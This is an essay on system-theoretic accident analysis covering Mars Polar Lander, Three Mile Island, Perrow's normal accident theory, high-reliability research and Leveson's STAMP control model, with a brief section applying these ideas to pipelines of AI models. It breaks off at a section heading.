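# System-theoretic accident analysis: normal accidents, STAMP and STPA, and their use on pipelines of AI models

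## Accidents in which every component works

System-theoretic accident analysis is a branch of safety engineering that explains accidents by how the parts of a system interact, and by how well the people, procedures and software in charge keep those parts within safe limits. Older methods mostly look for the part that broke. The field's two main theorists are the sociologist Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns small failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats an accident as a lapse of control and is the basis for STPA, a method of hazard analysis. Engineers have used STPA on spacecraft, missile defence and medical devices, and recently on systems that contain AI models.

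A standard example in this literature is the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Contact ended on schedule as the craft turned to enter the atmosphere, and was never regained. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded that the software had probably shut down the descent engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface (JPL, *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions*, 2000).

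The lander had three legs, which swung out at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. But the jolt of the legs swinging out could make a sensor give a brief false signal.

The software read each sensor 100 times a second. After two touchdown readings in a row it set a flag for that leg to "true", and nothing in the code ever set the flag back. JPL's board worked out that a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two readings in a row, and that one of between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, depending on when the readings fell. For about a minute the software could not act on the flag. That restriction ended when the radar measured a height of 40 metres.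 The software then checked each sensor for a touchdown reading at that moment, which would have meant the sensor was stuck. The jolt was long over by then, so the sensor read correctly and passed the check. The flag was still true, so the software cut the engines. John Casani, who chaired the board, told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that height and would have struck the ground at about 22, against a planned 2.4.

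Every component in this account works. The sensor recovers from the jolt, the radar measures the height, the processor runs its code and the engines stop on command. The problem was that the people who built one part did not know enough about another. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later a group of engineers went through the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The software designers had started the readings early to keep the load on the processor steady, since sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, which might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment. The flaw came to light only when an engineer testing the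 next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go of it, and saw the engines cut out anyway. The fix was one line of code that resets the flag.

### Whether the software met its specification

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), counts the lander among the accidents in which the components satisfied their specified requirements, but Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented". Both can be right, because there were two specifications. The requirements for the whole system included a sentence forbidding any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). Engineers omitted that sentence when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The software specification still called for readings at 100 times a second, a check for stuck sensors when the restriction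 ended, and a landing signal based on two consecutive readings from any one good sensor. The code did all of this, if the specification is read literally. Whether every part of the lander met its specification therefore depends on which document is meant, since the software satisfied the software specification but not the system requirements.

The board had no flight data to confirm its diagnosis, because the project had left out telemetry during the descent to save money. It considered 33 ways in which the lander could have been lost and judged seven of them plausible, including an unsurvivable landing site and a parachute that came down on top of the lander. It could not rule the others out, but still wrote that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause. Its confidence came from two ground tests of the next lander's legs, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Three of the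 six leg deployments gave a false signal that would have cut the engines, with at least one in each test. A separate inquiry, in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), put the conclusion more carefully: if the lander got as far as powered descent, early shutdown is "almost certain", but there is no way to know whether it got that far. This wording seems better, because the leg tests are strong evidence of what the software would have done after the legs came out but don't show that the lander survived until then. The flaw was in the code whether or not it destroyed this spacecraft.

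### Two kinds of accident

A *component failure accident* is caused by one or more parts failing to meet their specification. A heat shield holed by a micrometeoroid, another of the board's seven candidates, would have caused one. A *component interaction accident* comes from the combined behaviour of parts that each met their specification, and the early engine shutdown is one in the sense just described. Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that computers have made the second kind more common. One reason is that software rarely wears out or breaks. When it contributes to an accident, the usual cause is a flawed requirement that the program implements correctly.

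A *loss* is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, here a wrecked spacecraft. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For the lander, one hazard is falling too fast for its legs to withstand landing on hard ground.

Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from losses, such as harm to people or property. When accidents can arise from interactions between parts, a system can have reliable parts and still be unsafe, or be safe despite unreliable parts.

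| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A lift brake that grips every time the car moves too fast | Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software, which repeats the early shutdown whenever the same false signal occurs |
| **Unreliable** | A railway signal that often breaks down and always shows red when it does | A smoke alarm that sometimes stays silent in a fire |

The broken railway signal delays trains and hurts nobody. The lander's software was unsafe on that craft, but the same code would be harmless on one whose legs came out without a jolt, which is why Leveson says that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. The rows describe the part itself, and the columns describe how it behaves within a particular system.

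In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) grants that making parts highly reliable prevented accidents in relatively simple electromechanical systems, but she objects to assuming the same of systems full of software. Measures meant to increase reliability sometimes cause problems themselves. Her 2004 paper describes a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software to protect against errors in either. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

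### What the older methods take in and give out

Three methods did most of the work of hazard analysis before STPA, and they remain in wide use.

*Fault tree analysis* starts from one unwanted event, such as "engines stop above the ground". Analysts use what they know about the system to reason backwards to the event's possible causes, and from those to further causes. An OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The analysts stop at basic events, typically the failure of a single part. The analysis yields the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the unwanted event and, where failure rates are known, its probability. A fault tree can include an event that involves no broken part if an analyst thinks of it. After the lander's sister craft was lost in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts worked through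 a fault tree of the landing, and JPL's board found that the tree included a premature touchdown signal. The experts had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing. Their final report is dated two days before the landing. The method could therefore represent this accident, but the experts lacked a correct account of how working code would produce the event on their tree.

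*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. The result is a table with a row for each failure, often with a severity rating. The lander project did this type of analysis at system level. The method is limited because every row begins with a failure. JPL's board describes a test based on the same reasoning, in which engineers ran the landing software with one sensor stuck permanently on. The software marked that sensor as bad and ignored it, and the shutdown came at the right time. This gave the team some confidence, but nobody tested a healthy sensor that gives a false signal for a few hundredths of a second.

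*Hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team from different disciplines starts with a detailed drawing of a plant and a statement of what each section should do. The team goes through the drawing section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure to describe possible deviations, for example "no flow" in a cooling pipe. For each deviation that seems credible, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action to take. HAZOP covers deviations as well as failures, and a deviation can arise when every part works, for example when a computer opens a valve at the wrong moment. Versions for control systems add "early" and "late", and "touchdown signal, early" would have been a natural entry for the lander, though a team without the sensor engineer might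 not have found the cause.

### What a billion-to-one figure leaves out

Safety engineers often protect against failures by adding barriers, so that several things must go wrong at once. In a fault tree each new barrier is one more input to an AND gate. Suppose a plant has three shut-off systems, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The chance that all three fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

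or once in a billion. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which means that when one system has failed, the others still fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Shared causes break this assumption easily. If one in every hundred failures of the first system comes from a power cut that also disables the other two, all three fail together at least once in 100,000 demands, which is ten thousand times as often as the first calculation suggests.

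Analysts know about shared causes and have ways of allowing for them. But even a perfectly independent set of barriers leaves a second gap, which shows up when the chance of a loss on a given demand is written out in full:

P(loss) = P(loss | all three fail) × P(all three fail) + P(loss | at least one works) × P(at least one works)

The figure of one in a billion limits only the first term, not the second. Quoting it as the probability of an accident sets the second term to zero, because it assumes that one working barrier is always enough. All three systems work on 99.7% of demands. If the design is wrong for one demand in 10,000, so that the systems work as designed but shut a valve that should stay open, a loss occurs about once in 10,000 demands, and making the systems more reliable does not reduce that rate.

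On the lander, extra sensors may have made matters worse. A signal from any one of the three legs could stop the engines, which protected against a dead sensor but gave a false signal three chances to occur. In the vacuum chamber, three of six leg deployments gave a signal that would have cut the engines. If each leg has an even chance of doing this, and the legs are independent, the probability that at least one of the three does it is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. With a single sensor it would be 1/2. These figures are rough, because six deployments are little evidence and the legs may well not be independent, but it is fairly clear that the extra sensors raised the chance of a false shutdown.

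### From landers to learned models

Similar accidents can happen in a *pipeline of AI models*, a system in which one model's output becomes input or instructions for another model or tool. Suppose a clinic uses one language model to shorten patients' messages, a second to rank the summaries by urgency, and a booking program to assign appointments in that order. A patient reports chest pain that began an hour ago. The first model, which is limited to 20 words, leaves out when the pain began, though everything it includes is accurate. The second model ranks the summary sensibly given what it contains, and the patient gets an appointment for next week. Each model might still do well when tested separately.

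This is close to what happened when a sentence in one of the lander's requirements documents was left out of the other. But the lander's engineers could trace the flag through a diagram of the code, find the missing line and add it. A model that learns its behaviour from data contains no such line, and seldom has a specification complete enough to say that the model met it. STPA grew out of accidents in systems that engineers had specified and could read, so it is an open question whether they can use it on systems built from learned models.

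## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, overheated, and more than half of its core melted. Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the accident on one failed valve and on operators who then did not follow the correct procedures. Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission, disagreed. He held that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on safety in risky organisations. He made his case first in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999).

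### Three Mile Island

A reactor of this type has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the core under high pressure and passes its heat to the secondary loop, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. Perrow counts four failures. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a course at Ohio University, lists them in order.

Pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. The loop then no longer carried heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves, and eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem. Meanwhile the reactor had shut itself down, which stopped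 the chain reaction, but the fuel goes on releasing heat for days after a shutdown. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let water out of the primary loop. It should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. Its indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the order to close, so the operators had every reason to think it was shut. All four failures occurred within 13 seconds.

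No instrument measured how much water was in the reactor, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half, which cushions the pipes against shocks. As water escaped and the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the loop, and the level in the pressurizer rose even though the reactor was draining. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling up, because a shock could then burst a pipe. So when emergency pumps began to inject cold water, the operators cut the flow back.

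The Union of Concerned Scientists reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while only 50 were coming in. The loss can't have continued at that rate, since Piccard puts the total at 32,000 gallons in 140 minutes, or about 230 a minute on average.

There were signs of a leak. For example, about 15 minutes into the accident, the tank that collected water from the relief valve became so full that its own relief valve opened. The operators discounted such signs. According to Perrow, people in this position choose a tentative account of what is happening, find that the first few readings fit it, and forget that it was tentative. They are then puzzled by readings that contradict the account, instead of treating them as clues that it is wrong. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001),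 Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

Perrow adds that three of the four failures had happened before and that the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. He found the valve light's flaw again at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A faulty 46-cent chip turned a zero into a two in a routine test message, and command posts received a warning of incoming missiles. NORAD's staff knew what they had set the equipment to send, but had no monitor showing what it actually sent.

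### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. It has little to do with how many parts there are or how advanced they are. Building fighter aircraft is difficult, but Perrow calls the work linear because the steps follow an expected order and a fault at one station stays visible there. He also calls an unplanned interaction linear if it is obvious, as when a crane's cable breaks above a boiler and everyone can see what will happen next.

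His criteria for a complex system are:

- parts that stand close together although they have nothing to do with each other
- shared connections, so that one fault disables several parts at once
- subsystems that are linked and hard to isolate
- few possible substitutes for staff or materials
- unfamiliar feedback loops
- many controls that affect each other
- indirect information about what is going on
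- limited understanding of the process itself

Three Mile Island meets most of these. On the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, physical closeness alone was enough to create a connection between the cargo and the engine that nobody had designed. The ship scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, thinned, flowed along the floor to a shaft seal and leaked into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

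Even in complex systems, most interactions are linear. According to Piccard's summary, perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in a system prone to normal accidents, compared with 99 per cent in others.

A system is *tightly coupled* to the extent that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack to intervene. In such a system, steps can't be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to get the result, and there are few spare supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and backups must be built in from the start because there will be no time to improvise them. A university has time to find a substitute for an absent teacher, but engineers can't pause a chemical reaction while they look for a part. Improvisation still works sometimes. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept the coolant moving after the accident with two pumps built for another purpose. One soon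 failed, but the other ran for days.

Perrow plotted industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, genetic engineering |
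| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, junior colleges, single-purpose agencies such as the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, military adventures, agencies with many goals |

Perrow expects *normal accidents*, also called system accidents, in the complex, tightly coupled systems in the top right cell. Complexity allows several small failures to interact in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads the damage before anyone has worked out what is wrong. He classes dam failures as component failure accidents because, although they can be disastrous, their cause is usually plain.

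Perrow used "normal" to mean built into the system, not frequent. The American nuclear industry filed about 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth described accidents, meaning events that disrupted a whole subsystem or more. He thought 5 to 10 per cent of these were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

### One organisation, two demands

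Perrow's theory also covers who should make decisions. A tightly coupled system needs fast, coordinated responses, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so it calls for central control and procedures that operators follow without argument. In a complex system, trouble comes from small failures that only the people working closest to them can make sense of, so operators need the freedom to depart from procedure. A dam can be run centrally and a university can leave most decisions to its departments, but a nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so it needs central control and operator discretion at the same time.

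Perrow says he kept returning to this problem because he could see the need for both central and local control but "could not find a way to have both". He found that managers and designers prefer to keep power at the centre, so risky systems mostly err towards centralisation. He gives examples of this tension from chemical plants, where operators overrode an automatic system to isolate and shut down parts of the plant by hand.

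This argument is why Perrow doubted that better management would be enough. At Three Mile Island the operators followed their training when they cut back the cold water, which made things worse. But if an organisation encourages operators to ignore their training, that will sometimes cause an accident too.

### Redundancy, and what to give up

Perrow argues that adding a second part to back up an unreliable one, the usual engineering remedy, also gives the system another part that can fail and more ways for parts to affect each other. He draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that failures with a shared cause result from the growing complexity of designs. Engineers often add that complexity to prevent such failures.

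Safety devices can also start an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The piece did not appear on the blueprints. A short circuit in a testing device left one of NASA's Ranger probes without power when it reached the Moon. The extra touchdown sensors on Mars Polar Lander are another example. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that staff may also neglect a check when they know someone else will repeat it, and that managers may run a plant harder because they believe the backups make it safe.

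Perrow argues that redundancy helps less, and may do harm, in systems that are already hard to understand. This does not show that redundancy usually does harm. A second pump, for example, protects well against the random breakdown of the first.

If neither reorganisation nor backups can remove the risk, the remaining choice is which systems to keep. Perrow ranked technologies by their potential for catastrophe, from either kind of accident, and by the cost of doing without them. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought their potential for catastrophe was high and the alternatives were cheap. He would restrict some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA, and would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. Chemical plants are in the same cell as nuclear plants on his first chart, so the recommendation to abandon nuclear power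 does not follow from complexity and coupling alone. It depends heavily on his estimate of the cost of alternatives, which a reader can reject while accepting his theory of accidents.

### Whether something has to fail first

Perrow defines a system accident as an unanticipated interaction of multiple *failures*, whereas a component interaction accident, in Leveson's sense, can happen without any failure. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raise this objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, and argue that Perrow, like the engineers he criticises, assumes that accidents must begin with a failure. Leveson built her own model, STAMP, without that assumption.

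The gap between Perrow and Leveson is narrower than it looks, because Perrow includes many kinds of failure: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers left a sentence out of Mars Polar Lander's software specification, and that omission would count as a failure of design or procedure on his list. An accident with no component failures in Leveson's sense can therefore still contain a failure in Perrow's. I still think the difference is more than wording, because an analyst who starts from a list of failures can include a design error only after noticing it, and nobody had noticed the one in Mars Polar Lander.

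Perrow himself came close to dropping the requirement that a normal accident involve failures. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq, in clear weather and on an announced flight. Scott Snook, who studied the case at West Point, called it a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of safe operation, the fighter crews, the radar aircraft's crew and the helicopter crews had each made small departures from written procedure that saved time and did no harm by themselves. Snook calls this "practical drift". On the day of the shootdown, the departures combined. Perrow praises the analysis in the 1999 edition of his book, but in his 2001 article he again includes failures among the causes, attributing the event partly to "a great many small mistakes".

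### The challenge from high-reliability research

Organisational researchers including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied hazardous organisations that seemed to have very few accidents. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, firefighting teams, American air traffic control and power grid management. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as a *high-reliability organisation* if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed catastrophically but did not.

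The researchers credited these organisations with four habits:

- They agree that safety matters as much as performance.
- They study mistakes and near misses, and use stories and simulations to learn about accidents they have not had.
- They use redundancy freely. On a carrier at least three people, under the eye of a senior officer, control the setting of the gear that stops landing aircraft.
- They combine central and local control. The Navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing.

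The last of these is a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma. According to Weick, long shared training lets people act independently and still act alike.

Dulac and colleagues reject most of this, and in doing so defend Perrow. They first object that an organisation where something could go wrong every second has 86,400 chances of failure a day, so it could suffer a catastrophe daily and still pass Roberts's test. Accident rates for a given activity would be a better measure, by which carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

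Their main reply is that the systems in these studies were not the kind Perrow was writing about. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The researchers wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The sailor has authority only to abort, which is a simple decision, and a needless abort does little harm. In a tightly coupled system, uncoordinated local decisions can be disastrous. When a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions without knowing how they affected the others.

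This defence is strong for carriers in peacetime. I am less sure about air traffic control. Perrow's chart puts airways on the tightly coupled side, although near the middle, and he had already remarked that separation rules loosened the system. If an industry's position on the chart can change after its safety record is known, no safe industry can count against the theory. Dulac and colleagues do at least point to design features that anyone could have checked beforehand.

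They also think Perrow gave up too early. In their reading, he considers only redundancy as a remedy and so concludes that accidents are inevitable. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous action. Connectors of different shapes make it hard to wire two parts together wrongly. Designers also need not foresee every cause of an accident to reduce the harm, since lifeboats help whatever makes a ship sink.

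The criticism overstates Perrow's position. His 2001 article recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and suggests moving the pools of spent fuel that sit on top of some reactors, since engineering does not require that location. He also cites the jet engine as simpler in its interactions than the piston engine it replaced. He disagrees with Leveson's group about how much safety such changes can add at a price people will pay. Complexity and tight coupling usually make a plant more efficient, and reactor operators must remove heat for days after a shutdown, whatever the reactor's design.

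### Sagan's comparison and Perrow's replies

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined how well each school explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, he found high reliability theory inadequate, though the case should have favoured it, since few organisations had more reason to be careful. Training was often ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and the lessons they did draw could make matters worse. Sagan attributed much of this to groups within the services whose interests competed with safety.

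Perrow adopted two of Sagan's ideas and said he should have stressed both more in his own book. The first is that people in uncertain conditions reason with limited information, and the second is that groups use organisations for their own ends. However, an obvious weakness of the evidence is that none of the near misses became an accidental nuclear war, so someone who believes in high reliability can read the same record as one of errors caught in time.

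Perrow also responded to the high-reliability researchers on air traffic control. He had once interviewed controllers and concluded that safety was their first concern, but he later decided that his questions had suggested that answer. The journalist William Langewiesche, who did not assume that safety came first, found that controllers judged themselves by how efficiently they filled landing slots and treated safety as a limit they had to respect. If Langewiesche is right, the claim that safety is an agreed priority looks doubtful, and so does Dulac and colleagues' remark that air traffic control is among the organisations whose main purpose is safety.

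The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island, the accident that gave rise to Perrow's theory, was not a normal accident. In his view, management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain it well enough, and this kind of explanation fits many more disasters than Perrow's does. He had earlier complained that complexity and coupling are too loosely defined to measure.

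Perrow's own writing supports both objections. If three of the four failures had happened before, a well-run company might have learned from them, and he concedes that people at all levels of this company did not seem to have tried very hard. He also says that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. As for measurement, his 2001 article first lists marine transport and the air transport system as complex and tightly coupled, but its chart two columns later puts marine transport and airways on the linear side.

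On management, Perrow answers that even a company that tried hard would eventually have had such an accident. He also argues more generally that hindsight misleads investigators. They find two conditions after an accident and blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had both and ran safely. Since most organisations have some bad management, an inquiry that looks for it will nearly always find it. I think the hindsight argument is his best reply, but it applies equally to his own method, because he too chose accidents first and then looked for complexity and coupling in the systems that had them.

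### Tests on refineries

Comparing many plants, including those that had no accidents, avoids this problem. Frederick Wolf, a chemical engineer, noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that very few people had tested the theory since 1984, and set out a statistical test for that industry. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he studied 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997. He used an organisation's available resources as a factor associated with coupling, reasoning that an organisation with more to spare has more slack. Availability of resources was related to reliability at a significance level of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about once in a hundred such samples.

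Perrow welcomed Wolf's work with Eli Berniker on the same industry, and wrote that they had measured complexity and coupling effectively and that their results supported and extended his theory. The 2002 result is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. A significance level does not show how large an effect is. Resources also buy maintenance, training and experienced staff, so Hopkins would expect the same relationship from his theory of bad management. Berniker himself noticed that the oldest refineries in their sample, at about 70 years, were also the largest and most complex, because successive owners had added and connected new processes over decades. Such a plant may have accidents because of its complexity, its size or its old pipes.

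Wolf measured reliability, whereas Perrow's claim concerns one rare type of accident. Worn pipes and careless contractors lower reliability without any unexpected interaction. To test the claim, researchers would have to separate system accidents from the far more common component failures at each plant without knowing how complex the plant was. Even 70 refineries over five years might produce too few system accidents to compare.

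## Accidents as inadequate control: the STAMP model

Perrow's theory identifies the kinds of system that are prone to accidents, but it gives the engineers of a particular plant little advice beyond making it simpler and adding slack. Leveson's 2004 model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is meant for use on one system at a time. An analyst using it asks why the controls on a system did not prevent an accident, whether or not any part broke.

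### Objections to chains of events

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events, and they choose where the chain starts, because something always came earlier. At a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, a worker washing pipes left out a disk that should have closed off part of the pipework, and the leak that followed became the worst industrial accident in history. The chain could start with the missing disk, or with the company's earlier decisions to save money by shutting off refrigeration, putting off maintenance and cutting staff. Leveson argues that by then any small slip would have been enough to cause a disaster. Nobody can check what would have happened with the disk in place, but her claim is plausible because a similar leak a year earlier had done far less harm.

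The choice also depends on the investigator's aim. An investigator looking for someone to blame can stop at the first person who broke a rule. There nearly always is one, because workers seldom follow written procedures exactly (production can collapse when they do so in protest). Leveson therefore finds it unsurprising that investigators attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error.

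People can agree on the events in an accident and still interpret the links between them differently. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart used R for Rozo, but in the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the entry. For example, the captain did not check the entry with the other pilot, the chart and the computer used different identifiers, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate names, and no worldwide standard covered such databases. Each explanation accounts for the whole sequence but places the fault with someone different.

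Event chains also describe component failures better than design errors. A pump stopping is a clear event, and an engineer can respond by buying a better pump or adding a second one. A missing requirement, like the one in Mars Polar Lander's software specification, produces no such event. Leveson complains of fault trees with a box labelled "Software Fails", which gives an engineer nothing to look for. Feedback is also hard to represent as a chain, because each event in a loop is both a cause and an effect of the others.

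A chain of events can still be an accurate description of an accident. An analyst using STAMP begins with the events, then asks why nothing prevented them.

### Safety constraints

The basic unit of STAMP is the *safety constraint*, a condition on the system's behaviour that must hold for the system to avoid a hazard. One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything else as it was. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the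 contents escaped into the air.

Every part met its specification, so this was a component interaction accident. Nobody had given the programmers the constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Leveson turns this into a requirement that the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Taken literally, that would not have been enough, because the water was already flowing, but too slowly. Either the water flow has to reach a stated minimum before any catalyst goes in, or the computer has to keep adjusting the flow during an alarm.

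Mechanical equipment comes with many constraints built in, because its parts can only move in certain ways. Software has no such limits, so designers must think of each constraint and write it in. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility".

### The control loop and its four conditions

A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that issues *control actions*, which are commands meant to keep a process within its constraints. *Feedback* is information about the process that returns to the controller. In the English plant, the controller was a computer that acted through valves and received feedback from sensors. A person often supervises such a computer, which adds a second loop around the first.

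Leveson takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four conditions that a controller must meet to control anything.

| The controller needs | What goes wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | It aims at the wrong state, or ignores a limit that matters | The reactor's computer had no instruction to keep enough cooling water flowing |
| A way to act on the process | It may detect a danger but cannot remove it | A collision-avoidance system advises a pilot, who does not respond |
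| A model of the process | It gives commands that suit some other state | Software raises the landing gear while the aircraft is on the ground |
| A way to observe the process | Its model goes out of date and nothing corrects it | The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the order to close, not the valve's position |

A controller's *process model* is its representation of the current state of what it controls. For a person this is a mental model, while for a program it may be only the values of a few variables and rules for how they relate and can change. A thermostat needs one or two variables, and air traffic control needs many. Leveson says that accidents, especially component interaction accidents, most often come from a mismatch between the process model and the actual process, though she gives no count.

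A process model can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misread. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the steering software misread an error message from another unit as data about which way the rocket was pointing, and it sent commands based on that wrong orientation. If a process responds slowly, the controller's model also has to be good enough to predict the effect of each command, because a controller that waits to see the effect will send the next command too late.

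A person who supervises a computer needs a model of both the process and the computer. The pilots at Cali, for example, did not understand how the flight computer labelled beacons. Software that only gives advice also needs a correct model of the process, because a person acts on that advice and the software is therefore still part of the control loop. For this reason, Leveson rejects the common argument that such software is not critical to safety.

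### From the operator to the regulator

Operators are controllers, but their managers also control them through procedures, training and staffing. Company executives control the managers through policy and budgets, regulators control the company through rules and certification, and legislatures control the regulators through laws and funding. Commands go down this hierarchy, and feedback comes back up as reports and audits, or as accidents when other feedback has not worked. The whole arrangement is called the *control structure*. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include shared values and workplace culture as well as orders.

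The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 involved several levels of control. The physical control was an O-ring, a seal that should have kept hot gas inside a booster rocket. Earlier launches had eroded these seals and engineers had raised concerns about cold weather, so NASA's managers had feedback that the seals were not working well. The reviews before each flight should have settled such concerns but did not.

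Leveson draws the hierarchy twice, once for a system's development and once for its operation, because designers make assumptions that the people who run the system can break. Designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, so the safety analysis no longer held even though nobody had changed the pacemaker.

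### Several controllers, one process

Two controllers can each do their job properly and still leave a process uncontrolled. Jacques Leplat, whose studies of industrial accidents Leveson uses, found this at the boundary between two departments of a steelworks. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and each department waited for the other to repair it. Places where responsibilities overlap are also dangerous. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67 per cent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment happened where groups worked on the same thing, although such places were a small share of all work areas.

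In 1994, American fighters shot down American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, and Leveson finds both problems in the case. A surveillance officer believed that her job was to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller for the area north of that line believed that she was also tracking aircraft in his area, and he acted on that belief. The helicopters normally flew only near the edges of the no-fly zone, where procedures were vague. An Army base controlled their flights, while an Air Force base controlled all other flights in that airspace, and the lowest-ranking commander with authority over both bases was far above either in the chain of command.

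### Drift towards risk

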